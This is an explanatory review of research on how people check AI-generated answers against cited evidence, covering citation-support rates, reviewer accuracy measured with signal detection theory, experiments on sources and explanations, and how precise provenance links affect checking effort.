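# How people check AI answers against evidence, and how the layout of that evidence affects them

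## What checking an AI answer against evidence involves

AI systems built on large language models now summarise patient records, answer search queries and compile research reports. Many of them show their evidence with the answer, which may be the document they summarised, a table, or a list of web pages with numbered links. Anyone who wants to rely on the answer has reason to check it against that evidence, because language models sometimes produce fluent statements that nothing in the evidence supports.

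Here, a reviewer is anyone who judges an AI output against evidence, from a person reading a search result to a physician approving a discharge summary. A claim is a single statement in the answer that a reviewer can check on its own. Evidence supports a claim if it establishes the claim when read alone. Research on this kind of checking is scattered across fields. Computer scientists count how often citations fail, and interface designers run experiments on how people use citations. But much of our knowledge about page layout comes from older psychology experiments in which students were learning from a text and had no errors to catch.

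### One summary and its source

Suppose a hospital ward sends this (invented) letter to a patient's family doctor:

> Mrs Hale, 71, came to us on 3 March after two days of breathlessness. Her chest X-ray showed fluid at the base of the left lung. We started furosemide 40 mg once a day, and by 7 March she had lost 3 kg. On 5 March we stopped her lisinopril because her potassium had risen to 5.9. She went home on 8 March. Please repeat her blood tests in a week.

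An AI system condenses the letter to three sentences:

> Mrs Hale came to hospital with breathlessness. The ward halved her lisinopril. She has no drug allergies.

The letter supports the claim about breathlessness. It contradicts the claim about lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, because the ward stopped the drug altogether. It contains nothing about allergies. To check the claims, the doctor has to open the letter, find the passage relevant to each one, compare the two, and decide what to do.

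**Opening the evidence** is easy when a one-page letter lies next to the summary. It takes more effort when the evidence is behind a numbered link, and many users never click. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps a reader of a cited answer goes through and the effort each one takes. Looking at a citation number takes almost no effort but gives almost no idea of what the source contains. Reading the source takes more effort, and readers only learn whether it was worth opening after they have opened it. Some citations point to sources that do not exist, which *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats as a separate failure from citing real sources that do not back the claim.

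**Finding the passage** is easy for lisinopril, since the doctor can search for the word. The allergy claim is harder to check. A search for "allergy" returns nothing, but the letter could still describe one in other words, such as "came out in a rash with penicillin", so the doctor has to read the whole text to be sure it doesn't. That takes a few seconds for six sentences but could take an afternoon for a long clinical guideline. The source may also merely cite another work on the point, which the reviewer then has to open as well. Kambhamettu and colleagues call such a source second-degree evidence.

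A doctor can miss the error in the lisinopril claim when **comparing** it with the letter. The claim and the passage name the same drug and both describe a reduction, so a doctor who checks only that the letter deals with lisinopril will accept the claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected real cases like this from the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. One summary described the Artemis II crew as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page described a flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit. Evidence can also support only part of a claim. If the summary had read "breathlessness and chest pain", the letter would have supported half of the sentence. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts such claims in a separate category called partial support.

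**Deciding** depends on more than the comparison. The doctor can accept the sentence about breathlessness and correct the one about lisinopril. The doctor could delete the allergy claim, look in the practice's own records, or let the claim stand because the doctor has known Mrs Hale for twenty years. If the doctor accepts the lisinopril sentence, an experiment that records only the final verdict cannot show whether the doctor never opened the letter, missed the line, misread it, or noticed the mismatch and thought it too small to matter. The distinction matters because these failures call for different remedies.

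All of this draws on working memory, the small store in which people keep information active while they use it. It holds only a few items at a time and loses them within seconds unless the person rehearses them. To compare "halved" with the letter, the doctor has to remember the drug and the change until the right line comes into view. Switching windows, waiting for a page and scrolling past a banner all take up some of that memory, so the doctor may have to go back and reread the claim. In cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s on, this effort is called extraneous load because it comes from how material is presented and not from its content. A designer can remove the scrolling, though the pharmacology of lisinopril is equally hard in any layout.

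### Support, truth and where the evidence comes from

Checking a claim against evidence settles only whether the claim follows from the source. The claim that Mrs Hale has no allergies may well be true even though it lacks support. A date in the summary can match the letter and still be false, if the person who wrote the letter got it wrong. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions that a displayed citation tends to blur: whether the source exists, whether it backs the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

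Studies have produced conflicting results on how closely support and truth are related. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected Google's AI Overviews for about 3,500 health questions and used an AI model to grade them against checklists written by physicians. They found no relation between the share of an overview's statements that had support and its score for accuracy and completeness (a rank correlation of 0.01). Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. By contrast, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that claims in ChatGPT's answers had an average factuality score of 3.47 when the adjacent citation backed them and 2.84 when no retrieved page did.

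The two results can be partly reconciled. Agnoli and colleagues compared whole overviews, and 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, so the scores could depend only a little on whether the sentences present were supported. The ChatGPT figures are about individual claims, which are also what a reviewer checks. Lack of support is therefore probably a useful warning about a single claim but a poor guide to the quality of the whole answer.

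It also matters who chose the evidence. The ward's letter is supplied evidence, which the AI system and the reviewer both had in advance. If the letter doesn't mention allergies, a claim about them is unsupported, and the reviewer has nowhere else to look. Retrieved evidence is material that the AI system searched for and cites. When it doesn't support a claim, the reason is harder to determine. The system may have found the fact on a page it did not cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* reports that between 14% and 53% of claims are supported only by uncited search results, depending on the platform and setting. Or a cited page may have changed since the system read it. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category, largely because people were asking about the weather and the forecast pages had changed by the time the crawler reached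 them.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Researchers who test reviewers usually show them some outputs that are right and some that are wrong, often with seeded errors, which the experimenters put in on purpose. The obvious summary is the percentage of outputs that the reviewer judged correctly. That percentage depends on the mix:

overall accuracy = p × (accuracy on correct outputs) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on incorrect outputs)

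where p is the share of outputs that are correct. Take a reviewer who accepts everything without looking. Accuracy is 100% on correct outputs and zero on incorrect ones, so overall accuracy equals p. Take another who checks with some care, accepts 85% of the correct outputs and rejects 80% of the incorrect ones. When nine outputs in ten are correct, the careless reviewer scores 90% and the careful one 84.5%. When half are correct, the scores are 50% and 82.5%. Neither reviewer has changed at all. Since an experimenter who seeds errors also picks p, a single accuracy figure from such an experiment partly reflects that choice, and the only safe course is to report accuracy on correct and on incorrect outputs separately. The second of these shows overreliance, the acceptance of AI outputs that are wrong.

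Even two separate figures leave something tangled. A reviewer who catches more errors than a colleague may be better at telling right from wrong, or may simply reject more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar research in the 1950s, pulls these apart. Let H be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts and F the share of incorrect outputs that the reviewer accepts. Then

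sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, as the careless reviewer does. When H and F are both 100%, z is infinite, so researchers adjust such values slightly inward before calculating. A negative c means that the reviewer accepts outputs readily, and a positive c means that the reviewer accepts them reluctantly. The careful reviewer above has H = 0.85 and F = 0.20, which gives a d′ of 1.88 and a c of −0.10. This reviewer distinguishes right from wrong outputs fairly well and has almost no bias toward accepting or rejecting them. The formulas assume that the reviewer's impression of how well an output holds up follows a normal distribution,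 with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. This is seldom exactly true but is usually close enough for comparisons.

The same arithmetic applies to automatic checkers. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five of them on 208 claim-passage pairs that people had already labelled. They reported results for each class because a single accuracy figure depends on the class balance. H is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and F is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

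| Checker | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.46 | 1.38 | −0.59 |
| OpenScholar's judge | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.08 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.21 | 1.28 |

The five checkers in the table hardly differ in sensitivity, and with 208 pairs the small differences may well be noise, but their thresholds differ widely. AttrScore-3B accepts nearly half of the unsupported claims, while DeBERTa-NLI rejects three in four supported claims. When Goo and colleagues ran all five on one set of AI-written literature answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, mostly because the strict checkers rejected good citations.

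### How often cited sources fail to support the answer

That spread matters for every published rate, because nearly all of them now come from automatic checkers. An early study of generative search engines was published by Liu, Zhang and Liang in 2023. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Generative Search Engines* (2023), half of the responses lacked supportive citations and a quarter of the citations were irrelevant. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions and found that between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. All of those models are now old. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters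 judged more than 3,000 news answers and found serious sourcing problems in a third of them, though that category is broader than unsupported claims.

The most detailed data for 2026 are on Google's AI Overviews, but the estimates differ widely. Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 overviews from March and April into 98,020 claims and found 11.0% unsupported. Many of those overviews also cited social media or video pages that the crawler had skipped. If all of those pages had backed the claims counted as unsupported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Agnoli and colleagues, working in September, found that cited pages supported only 47.1% of the statements they could check. Their classifier was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (confidence interval 45% to 69%), which still leaves more than four in ten statements unsupported. For example, one overview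 advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages cited for that advice contained it.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that harder questions and a different checker explain the gap. The topic cannot explain it, since health was the best category for Xu and colleagues, with about 95% of claims supported (though from only 74 overviews). Difficulty seems to account for little of it. In the September data, support fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex, although even the simplest may have been harder than a trending search. Much of the rest probably comes from the method. Xu and colleagues let a claim pass if any page cited anywhere in the overview backed it, while Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement only against the pages attached to it. A reader who clicks the link beside a sentence checks the same way, and will find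 no support there more than 11% of the time.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, shows how much results depend on the checker. On the same 2,000 claims, one checker found 28.8% unsupported and another found 11.0%, with only 8.7% found unsupported by both. Both checkers found the highest rate of unsupported claims in finance. Comparisons between topics or systems made with the same checker deserve more trust than any absolute rate.

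Rates look worse for deep research agents, which run many searches and write long cited reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the leading commercial ones, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page backed the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. As in the lisinopril example, the subject was often right but the detail was wrong or missing. Results got worse with more searching. When the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims with factual backing fell from 79% to 17%; for Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The AI judge scored harshly, counting anything absent or uncertain as a failure, but it applied the same rule at every search depth, so the rule alone can't explain the decline.

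A claim that doesn't appear on its cited page may still be sound, because the mistake may be in the citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source deep research systems, in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In one of these systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembles the report. Only about 31% of those errors were statements without a basis in the agent's own material. The rest were citation mistakes, where the agent had the information but its citation was missing or incomplete.

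Even with a fixed body of evidence, a model's quotations can fail to fully support its claims. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections from four clinical guidelines and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. The best models' quotations fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations established the whole claim in only 37.1% of cases, and nearly all the rest gave partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, full support rose to 85.1%, so most of the evidence was in the guidelines but the model had quoted too little of it.

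Outright contradiction is comparatively rare. Of the claims that Xu and colleagues examined, 2.7% conflicted with a cited page, 1.4% had cited pages that disagreed with each other, and 7.0% appeared on no cited page. Reviewers of such answers will therefore meet unsupported claims, like the allergy example, about two and a half times as often as contradicted ones, like the lisinopril example. They can confirm that a claim is unsupported only by reading the cited pages to the end.

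## Whether reviewers open the evidence, and what explanations do to them

Few people who read a cited answer open its sources. In March 2025, 900 American adults shared their browsing records for Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). The records covered 68,879 unique searches, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, and about 18% of those searches produced an AI Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that when an overview appeared, people clicked a source cited in it in 1% of visits. With an overview, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one, and were more likely to end their browsing session.

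The differences between pages with and without an overview remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of query. But Google decides which searches get an overview, so the comparison can't establish that overviews make people stop clicking. The 1% figure also counts every visit, including those where someone only wanted to look up a bit of trivia and had no reason to check, so it is weak evidence of how often people check an answer they mean to act on.

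Checking rates are higher in experiments. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants moved the mouse over a citation number, which counted as a check, for 9.8% of cited answers. In an online experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), participants opened at least one source for 25.8% of the answers that had any. The same team watched 16 people over video calls as they answered questions with ChatGPT and thought aloud, and those people checked the sources of 63.8% of sourced answers. Having to explain their reasoning to a researcher gave them an extra motive to be thorough. Many of them had also asked ChatGPT for the sources, so they presumably wanted to look at them.

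### What unread citations do to trust

A citation can affect a reader who never opens it. Ding and colleagues had 303 participants type in ten questions each and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each participant saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. The researchers added the citations afterwards by searching the web for the text of the answer, so even the valid ones were pages on the topic that ChatGPT had not used. Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

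For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with web addresses left over from other people's questions. They report that trust rose even then, but their regression makes this doubtful. Valid citations added 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 lower than valid ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. A gain that small could easily be chance, because individual ratings varied by more than two points and only about 870 answers had random citations.

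Participants trusted answers less when they had checked a citation. Ding and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means no longer monitoring them. On that reading, people checked because they already had doubts. The data would look much the same if checking had caused the doubts, though checking a random citation did not lower trust in the answers that followed. The study also counted moving the mouse over a citation number as checking, even though this displayed only the web address.

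Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger test with 4,927 participants chosen to represent the US adult population. Participants read AI Overviews on nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same wording, but one group of 785 also got clickable references, which raised trust by 0.091 on a seven-point scale. For each person in this group, three answers, picked at random from a set of seven, had one reference that was a broken link or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in answers with a bad reference was only 0.021 lower, which was not statistically significant.

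Bad references raised trust about as much as good ones, possibly because few people looked at them. References added about six seconds and a third of a click per question, mostly early in the session. Participants were paying the most attention on their first question, but those who saw a bad reference there trusted the answer no less. A reader could also open one of the good links and miss the bad one. The effect of references on trust was small, and it was measured by ratings on questions that mostly have no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether citations lead people to accept more errors.

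### How sources and explanations change decisions

Kim and colleagues measured decisions as well as ratings. They gave 308 participants eight yes-or-no trivia questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. An answer could come with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. Participants never learned how often Theta was right. To produce the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue for both the right and the wrong answers. The sources came from the AI search engine Perplexity and were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate.

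The table shows the percentage of answers that participants agreed with. The last two columns give rough estimates of sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c), calculated from those percentages. They are rough because the percentages pool participants and questions.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed, answer correct | Agreed, answer incorrect | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
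| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

With a bare answer, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so d′ is negative. This happened because Kim and colleagues tested 32 questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. People do worse than chance only when the wrong answer sounds more plausible, as it did here. The participants therefore had almost no knowledge of their own to check Theta's answers against, and a reviewer who knows the subject would probably do better in every row.

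Sources made participants more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with incorrect ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, rose by about half a point, while their threshold for agreeing hardly changed. Explanations mainly lowered that threshold, so participants agreed more often whether Theta was right or wrong. Adding an explanation to an incorrect answer that already had sources raised agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%.

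Sources alone may not be the best choice everywhere, because half of Theta's answers were wrong, far more than a reviewer would normally see. If nine answers in ten were correct and the agreement rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 74% with both sources and an explanation, 72% with an explanation only and 69% with sources only. Reviewers would still accept the fewest wrong answers with sources only. The best choice therefore depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

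Participants rejected about 27% of the incorrect answers that had sources and 19.5% of those that had none, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. They opened a source for a quarter of the incorrect answers that had them, and rejected 37.0% of that quarter. They rejected 24.2% of the rest. Weighted by the number of answers in each group, a little over half of the improvement comes from answers for which participants opened a source, and the remainder from answers for which they didn't.

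Opening an accurate source could reveal an error, and forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when it disagreed with the sources. The gain when participants didn't open the sources is harder to explain. They spent barely longer on answers whose sources they ignored (1.08 minutes) than on answers without sources (1.02 minutes), which suggests that the links didn't prompt them to think much harder. Someone who caught Theta in an error on one question may have been warier on the next. The difference between 24.2% and 19.5% is also small enough that chance could account for much of it.

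The benefit of opening a source is also uncertain because participants chose whether to click, and careful people may both click more and reason better. Clicking seems to be partly a personal habit, since 45 people opened sources for all four answers that had them, and neither the answer's correctness nor the presence of an explanation significantly affected clicking.

Participants agreed with an incorrect answer less often when it came with sources but no explanation than when it came with neither. Yet the sources made them more confident in their final decisions (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale), and they rated Theta's justification higher (3.90 against 2.81). Participants' trust also did not match their behaviour in a study of PaperTrail, an interface that divides answers into claims. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral recorded whether people accepted wrong answers, so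 their experiments could not have shown whether citations reduce overreliance.

### Reading passages or reading an explanation

Kim and colleagues let participants choose whether to open the evidence, whereas an earlier experiment showed it to them directly. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 statements each as true or false. The statements came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. The participants were in five groups of 16. The first group saw only the statements. The second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system had found in Wikipedia. The third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the statement was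 true and one that it was false.

Accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Passages took 2.53 minutes per statement and explanations took 1.01, so on average explanations gave about the same accuracy in well under half the time. But ChatGPT (the 2023 version of GPT-3.5) was right about only 78% of the statements, and the average doesn't show how people did on the rest. The table's columns cover the same two sets of statements for every group, including the groups that never saw the explanation.

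| Participants saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these statements as on the others, so they seem to have had little sense that anything was wrong. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations and each group had 16 participants, so each figure in the last column is based on roughly 70 judgements and could be off by several points.

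The tie between passages and explanations depends on how often the model was right. At the rates in the table, explanations give higher overall accuracy once the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was only just above that. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same rates give an overall accuracy of 84% with explanations and 78% with passages, but people reading explanations would still accept about two thirds of the model's errors. This projection assumes that a better model's errors are as easy to spot as GPT-3.5's. They may well be harder to spot, because a stronger model is less likely to make obvious errors.

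Both of the obvious remedies had drawbacks. Showing explanations for both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right, because people had to choose between two fluent arguments. Sometimes ChatGPT reached the same conclusion on both sides, which made the choice easy. People who saw the passages along with the explanation took 2.7 minutes per statement, slightly longer than those who saw only the passages, but caught fewer errors (43% against 54%). With groups this small, that gap could be due to chance. But the extra time suggests that they did read the passages, so neglecting the evidence is unlikely to be the only reason explanations mislead people.

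Among the cases where people with both the passages and the explanation were wrong but ChatGPT was right, 38% came from misreading the evidence. One participant found only a couple of Bee Gees tours in the articles but accepted the false statement that the band had toured eleven times. In another 29%, the passages did not contain enough information to decide. The search system had found all the necessary sentences for 81.5% of the statements, and nobody could have settled the rest from the passages alone.

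The experiment by Kim and colleagues partly replicates these results with about twenty times as many participants per condition and a newer model, GPT-4o. Explanations again increased agreement with wrong answers, but only from 78.2% to 82.8%, a much smaller effect than the drop in accuracy from 49% to 35% in Si and colleagues' study. However, Si and colleagues compared people who saw an explanation with people who saw no AI verdict, so the 14-point drop includes the effect of being told an answer at all. Kim and colleagues gave everyone Theta's answer and varied only the explanation. Much of the harm that Si and colleagues found may therefore come from the verdict rather than the explanation.

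### Explanations that a reader can verify

Explanations have long disappointed researchers who hoped they would help people catch AI errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The explanation does not have to describe how the AI arrived at the answer, so a justification that differs from the AI's actual route can still be useful if the reader can check it.

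They give the example of a maze. An AI system says that a route to the exit exists and draws it. Finding the route may take a long time, but a person can follow the line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Some problems in computer science also have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. Text can work this way too. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the system highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that names Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. Highlighting is much less useful when the question is whether a film review is positive. A system that wrongly answers yes could highlight real praise for the special effects in a review that goes on to condemn the film.

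Verification can also rule out the evidence given without settling the question. If a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another might exist. The person then has to solve the maze themselves and has saved no time. Similarly, a claim that the cited page doesn't support may have support on another page.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 experimental tasks from the literature. They look for complementary performance, where a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. They judged that explanations made verification possible in five of the tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. Three of the other 24 did too, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves, with the results already published. Whether an explanation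 "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement, and it would be easy to favour tasks where people had done well.

The experiments of Si and colleagues and Kim and colleagues were not on that list, so they are a fairer test of Fok and Weld's argument. The explanations ChatGPT wrote for them consist of further statements, and a reader who doesn't know the subject cannot tell the true ones from the invented ones. If Fok and Weld are right, such explanations should make people more willing to accept an answer without making them much better at judging it, and this is roughly what happened. In the earlier study, people with explanations scored 74% while ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict.

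Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which a reader can detect without outside knowledge. One of Theta's answers put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but its own population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make it roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of incorrect answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve incorrect explanations had such a flaw, so the difference could partly come from those particular questions. But Si and colleagues also found that when participants overcame a wrong explanation without passages to read, self-contradiction was the most common reason, at 41% of cases.

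The group that had both passages and an explanation is harder to reconcile with the theory. These people had what they needed to verify most of the explanations, and they took the time to read, but they caught only 43% of the errors. Fok and Weld could reply that verification is a matter of degree and that ten paragraphs of nearly 190 words each are a lot to search. This is reasonable, but it weakens the theory unless someone measures how hard verification is before looking at the results. Alternatively, people who have already read an explanation may look for passages that agree with it. Neither experiment tested this, but a new one could by showing the passages first and asking for a decision before revealing the explanation.

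### What a check costs and what it gains

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely on AI partly because they decide that checking its answers isn't worth the effort. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer, or of working it out themselves, against the benefit of getting it right. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort, so an explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, explanations didn't make checking much easier, because reading them took about as long as doing the task.

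Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the suggested route highlighted in the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced this overreliance. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes too, so the explanation had to save more effort than they had thought before it reduced overreliance.

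Other studies in the series directly varied the effort of using an explanation and the reward for a correct answer. A highlighted route is easy to follow, but with a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), people have to trace each move through the maze. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use, and also fell when a correct answer earned more money. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes. These results suggest that people's tendency to accept AI answers is not a fixed bias and that design can change it.

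The reasoning fits in one line. A reviewer gains from checking an answer if

q × r × L > k

where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, r is how much the check raises the chance of rejecting a wrong answer, L is the loss from accepting one, and k is the cost of the check. The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of the sizes. Opening a source went with a rise of 12.8 percentage points in the rejection of incorrect answers and took about one more minute. Suppose that the whole rise was due to the source, and that one answer in ten is wrong. A reviewer would then have to check about 78 answers, which takes well over an hour, to avoid accepting one error. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, it takes about 780 checks.

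Checking can also stop a reviewer from rejecting a correct answer, a benefit the formula leaves out. In the same data, participants who opened a source accepted 81.7% of the correct answers, and those who ignored the sources accepted 74.8%. If nine in ten answers are correct, counting this benefit reduces the number of checks per improved decision from 78 to about 13. Most of the improvement then comes from confirming correct answers that the reviewer would otherwise have doubted.

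This account would explain why hardly anyone opens the sources of an AI Overview about a trivial question, and why people check more when a researcher is watching. A physician who could harm a patient by relying on a wrong answer has a much larger L and should check even when errors are rare. The account also predicts that people will check less as AI systems improve, so the remaining errors, though fewer, would be more likely to go unnoticed.

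Under the usual definition of overreliance, anyone who accepts a wrong AI answer has relied on the AI too much. Fok and Weld object that the reviewer may have had good reason to accept it. If a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and defers to an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time, they have chosen well even when the system turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge the reviewer's strategy, by asking whether the reviewer could expect the AI to do better than they would themselves. However, outcomes are much easier to measure, and an unsupported claim can harm a patient even when the reviewer's strategy was sound.

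A common alternative to making checks easier is to make people engage, for example by having them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in earlier research such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a higher threshold for accepting answers than a gain in sensitivity. Making the evidence easier to use at least gives reviewers a chance to tell right answers from wrong ones.

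But effort and reward mainly explain whether people start checking. In a maze, anyone who follows the highlighted line can see where it crosses a wall, but web pages are rarely that clear. When participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened at least one source for an incorrect answer, they still agreed with the answer 63% of the time. After opening a source, they still had most of the checking to do. One link for the question about Brazil led to the CIA's entire entry on the country, where the reader had to find the population and then compare it with a figure for the whole continent.

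## How precisely the answer is linked to its source

A provenance link connects part of an answer to the evidence it is based on, which can be anything from a set of documents to one number in a table. A more precise link to the CIA's entry on Brazil, for example, would have taken readers straight to the population figure.

### From a list of sources to a table cell

Suppose the doctor wants to check the claim that the ward halved Mrs Hale's lisinopril. If the summary ends with a list of sources, the doctor learns only which documents the AI system used. A citation after each sentence narrows the search to one document, here the ward's letter. A link to a passage opens the letter at the right paragraph. If individual phrases are linked, the doctor can point at "halved her lisinopril" and the interface highlights "we stopped her lisinopril" in the letter. If the evidence is a medication chart,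 the link can lead to a single cell, such as the dose for 5 March.

A link can also be vague about which part of the answer it supports. If it covers a whole sentence containing three facts, a reader who doubts one of them has to go through the evidence for all three. In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much text a reader would have to read under each arrangement. They used news summaries for which people had already marked the supporting text, so the figures assume perfect links.

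| The link leads to | Characters to read, from a whole sentence | Characters to read, from a single fact |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 7,227 | 4,680 |
| Sentences in the source | 485 | 279 |
| Exact words in the source | 231 | 128 |

Most of the reduction in checking effort comes from citing something more specific than a whole document. Even so, most research still uses broad links. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of work on evidence-based text generation, found links to sentences in 12% of studies and links to individual words or word fragments in 2%.

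Shorter citations make answers faster to check, but the time saved is proportionally smaller than the reduction in text. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, built a system that picks out relevant spans of the source documents, sorts them into groups, and writes one sentence from each group, citing those spans. Its citations were on average 45 times shorter than those of a model that cited whole documents. Annotators deciding whether the citations fully supported a text needed 22 seconds instead of 47 for summaries, and 35 instead of 59 for answers to questions. They still had to understand the cited passage and compare it with the claim. The study used the annotators' own verdicts to measure support, so it can't show whether shorter citations led them to make more mistakes or fewer.

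### When a link looks worth following

A precise link saves time only for people who use it. Information foraging theory treats people looking for information somewhat like animals looking for food. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, took its central formula from biology:

R = U / (Ts + Th)

U is the value of the information a person gains, Ts is the time spent searching for sources, and Th is the time spent getting the information out of them. A good forager tries to make R, the gain per minute, as large as possible. Suppose two kinds of link each have an even chance of settling a doubt. The first leads to the exact sentence and takes ten seconds to use, so a person using such links settles three doubts a minute on average. The second leads to a long report and takes five minutes, so the average falls to one doubt every ten minutes.

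People have to guess at these values before they click, using cues such as the title or the words of a link, which the theory calls information scent. As *Information Farming* (2026) summarises the theory, people are more willing to spend effort on a source when its scent is strong, and may give up when it is weak. *SNIF-ACT* (Fu and Pirolli, 2007) turned this into a computer model of web browsing, in which a user judges the links on a page one by one and decides whether to click or go back. A bare citation number has hardly any scent, but a preview of the supporting sentence has a strong one and may settle the doubt without a click.

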